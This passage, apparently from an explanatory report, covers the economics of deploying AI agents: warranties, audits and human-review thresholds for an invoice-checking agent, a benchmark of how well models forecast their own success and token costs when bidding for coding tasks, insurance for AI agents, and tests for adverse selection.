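A digital signature proves to the invoice checker who sent an invoice, but if the dispute is about whether the price matches the contract, the company needs the contract.

### Warranties and human approval

A warranty makes the informed side pay when quality turns out bad. Suppose good used cars have a 5% chance of breaking down within a year, lemons have a 50% chance, and a repair costs $1,000. A one-year warranty then costs the owner of a good car $50 on average and the owner of a lemon $500. If buyers pay $200 more for a car with a warranty, only owners of good cars gain by offering one. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that insurers can help companies signal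 quality through warranties. But the seller has to be able to pay, and both sides have to be able to recognise a failure, so a warranty would do little for a customer who can't tell whether a £900 repair was necessary.

The invoice service could make suppliers repay any overpayment that an audit finds, plus a penalty. If audits catch one overpayment in five, an informed supplier keeps $1,000 four times out of five. Ignoring the fee, a $4,000 penalty would remove the expected profit. Honest suppliers might refuse these terms, because the agent sometimes overpays them by accident. The company could waive the penalty for suppliers who report an overpayment themselves.

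A human reviewer can check the largest deals. Suppose a review costs $30 and catches 90% of errors, and an error loses the full invoice amount. At an error rate of 2%, a review pays for itself on invoices above about $1,670. At 6.9%, the threshold falls to about $480. An owner who relied on the random test would leave every invoice between these amounts unchecked. Suppliers who learn the threshold can stay just below it, so reviewers should check some smaller invoices at random.

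Xie argues that an agent should ask a person only when the unresolved question is worth more than the delay, and that human review adds nothing if proof has already settled the question. Agents may also act too quickly for people to oversee them. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports that the insurance broker Lockton warns that human safeguards are becoming less effective, which could lead insurers to price autonomous transactions differently.

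### Agents that price their own work

An agent that sells its own work has to estimate its chance of success and its costs before it quotes a price. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested this ability in six older models on 93 coding tasks taken from real software problems on GitHub. Before each task, the model estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt and how many tokens it would use. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge.

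| Model | Average stated chance | Tasks solved | Tokens estimated | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

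All six models underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 30. Gemini was also far too confident, and the three GPT models were not confident enough. Only the two Claude models predicted their successes better than someone who knew only the average success rate.

Fradkin and Krishnan then turned these estimates into bids. A successful agent received a payment, and one that failed paid a $2 penalty. If p is the chance of success, the bid that breaks even is

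(token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p.

Excluding the token cost, Gemini's average stated chance of success implies a bid of about $0.15, but its real success rate implies $0.48. GPT-5.2's average stated chance implies $1.16, although no client in the simulation would pay more than $1. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%.

Gemini still made the largest profit. Each auction had only one bidder, which received the client's randomly drawn maximum price, so a low bid did not reduce its payment. Low bids did more harm when the models competed for 50 tasks. In one run, Gemini's overconfident bids won it work that other models were better suited to, and the group solved 23 tasks, compared with 27 when a central program assigned the work. But the models had solved 29 in an earlier run of the same market, so the difference may be due to chance.

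Telling the models about their past results raised their average stated chance of success from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%. Their profits hardly changed because they still could not predict which tasks they would fail. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest considering how accurate an agent's past forecasts were when comparing bids, and using reputation systems and escrow, in which a third party holds the payment.

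The clients in MarketBench had no private information. A real client may know that its code is unusually messy and accept a fixed quote for that reason. An agent that quotes the average cost of similar jobs would then attract the hard ones, even if its estimates were right on average.

### Insurance for AI agents

Owners can also insure against the loss. According to Fortune (2025), the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, planned to combine a safety standard, audits that try to make agents fail, and insurance priced by how safe the agent is. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the voice-AI company ElevenLabs received the first policy for an AI agent, covering leaked data and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements by the AI). Established insurers have added AI cover too. McGee's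 *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (2026) reports that CFC included it in an intellectual property policy.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from older policies that neither mention this risk nor charge for it. Trout works for AIUC, which gains if companies buy separate cover. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes insurers changing their policies to either cover the risk explicitly or exclude it.

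Premiums for ordinary technology policies with an AI clause don't reflect how the agent behaves. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says that insurers base them on revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims. Behaviour is hard to measure because the hallucination rate found in a test depends on who runs it, which questions they ask, which model version they use and what the business needs the agent for.

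Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that uses test results. It multiplies the cost of a failure, its probability and the amount of use, adjusts for the system, the industry and the risk of many simultaneous claims, and adds a profit margin. Until insurers have enough claims data, they would estimate the probability partly from tests under expected conditions. Red teaming, in which testers try to break the system, would show how costly a failure could be.

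A premium based on tests under expected conditions has the same weakness as the $20 fee. If those conditions are ordinary invoices, the test gives a failure rate of 2%, and the premium, before the profit margin, covers only 29% of the losses when 5% of suppliers are informed. Red teaming may find the format that the agent misreads, but it doesn't show how many suppliers know about it. Insurers with claims from many similar agents could estimate that share better than a single owner could.

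Insurers also face adverse selection from the owners who buy cover. Trout and colleagues consider this risk high by default, because owners know much more about their agents than insurers do. They suggest that insurers ask how much an agent can do without a person, who supervises it, and what incidents it has had, and then test the agent regularly.

Owners should check what a policy excludes. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use, so one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model for now. But it may be hard to tell whether the model or the owner's set-up was at fault. According to Li in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the main difficulty for insurers is that agents have sparse records and behave unpredictably.

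Insurance can also make owners less careful. Trout cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages safety. But Trout thinks that even crude premiums discourage excessive use if they rise with activity. Insurance is a poor remedy for frequent small losses like the invoice checker's, because the premium must cover the insurer's costs and profit as well as the losses. It makes more sense for rare losses that could ruin the owner.

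### Do the worse risks really buy more?

Siegelman (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, argues that courts and scholars exaggerate the problem of adverse selection. Siegelman accepts that it happens in some markets, but finds little evidence that customers generally predict their own losses better than insurers do, or that spirals of rising prices often destroy markets. In 1978, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not charge women more than men for the same pension, although women live longer on average. The economist George Benston warned that men would give up annuities as a result, but the annuity market survived.

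Lower-risk people sometimes buy more insurance, which economists call advantageous selection. Cautious people may be keener to buy insurance and less likely to need it. Einav and colleagues repeat a brokers' joke that buyers of long-term care insurance are the "healthy, wealthy, and anxious". Empirical studies have found adverse selection in some insurance markets and not in others, and advantageous selection in a few.

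The suppliers who most value same-day payment may also keep the tidiest books. A higher fee would then drive out the careless ones first and reduce the average loss. An insurer that has tested hundreds of AI agents may also predict an owner's losses better than the owner can.

The owner of the invoice service can find out whether selection is adverse or advantageous by charging randomly chosen suppliers different fees and then auditing the invoices of those who stay. The average loss per invoice will be higher in the higher-fee group if selection is adverse and lower if it is advantageous. In the example, the error rate would be 6.9% at a $20 fee if everyone stayed, and 11.3% at a $69 fee if half the honest suppliers left. To detect that difference reliably, the owner would need to audit one invoice from each of about 660 remaining suppliers per group.

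Insurers can do the same with premiums by offering the same policy at randomly chosen prices. Every buyer then has the same cover, so a difference in claims between the price groups points to a difference in who chose to buy. A higher claim rate among owners with more cover isn't enough to show this, because they may have been riskier from the start or become careless once covered.
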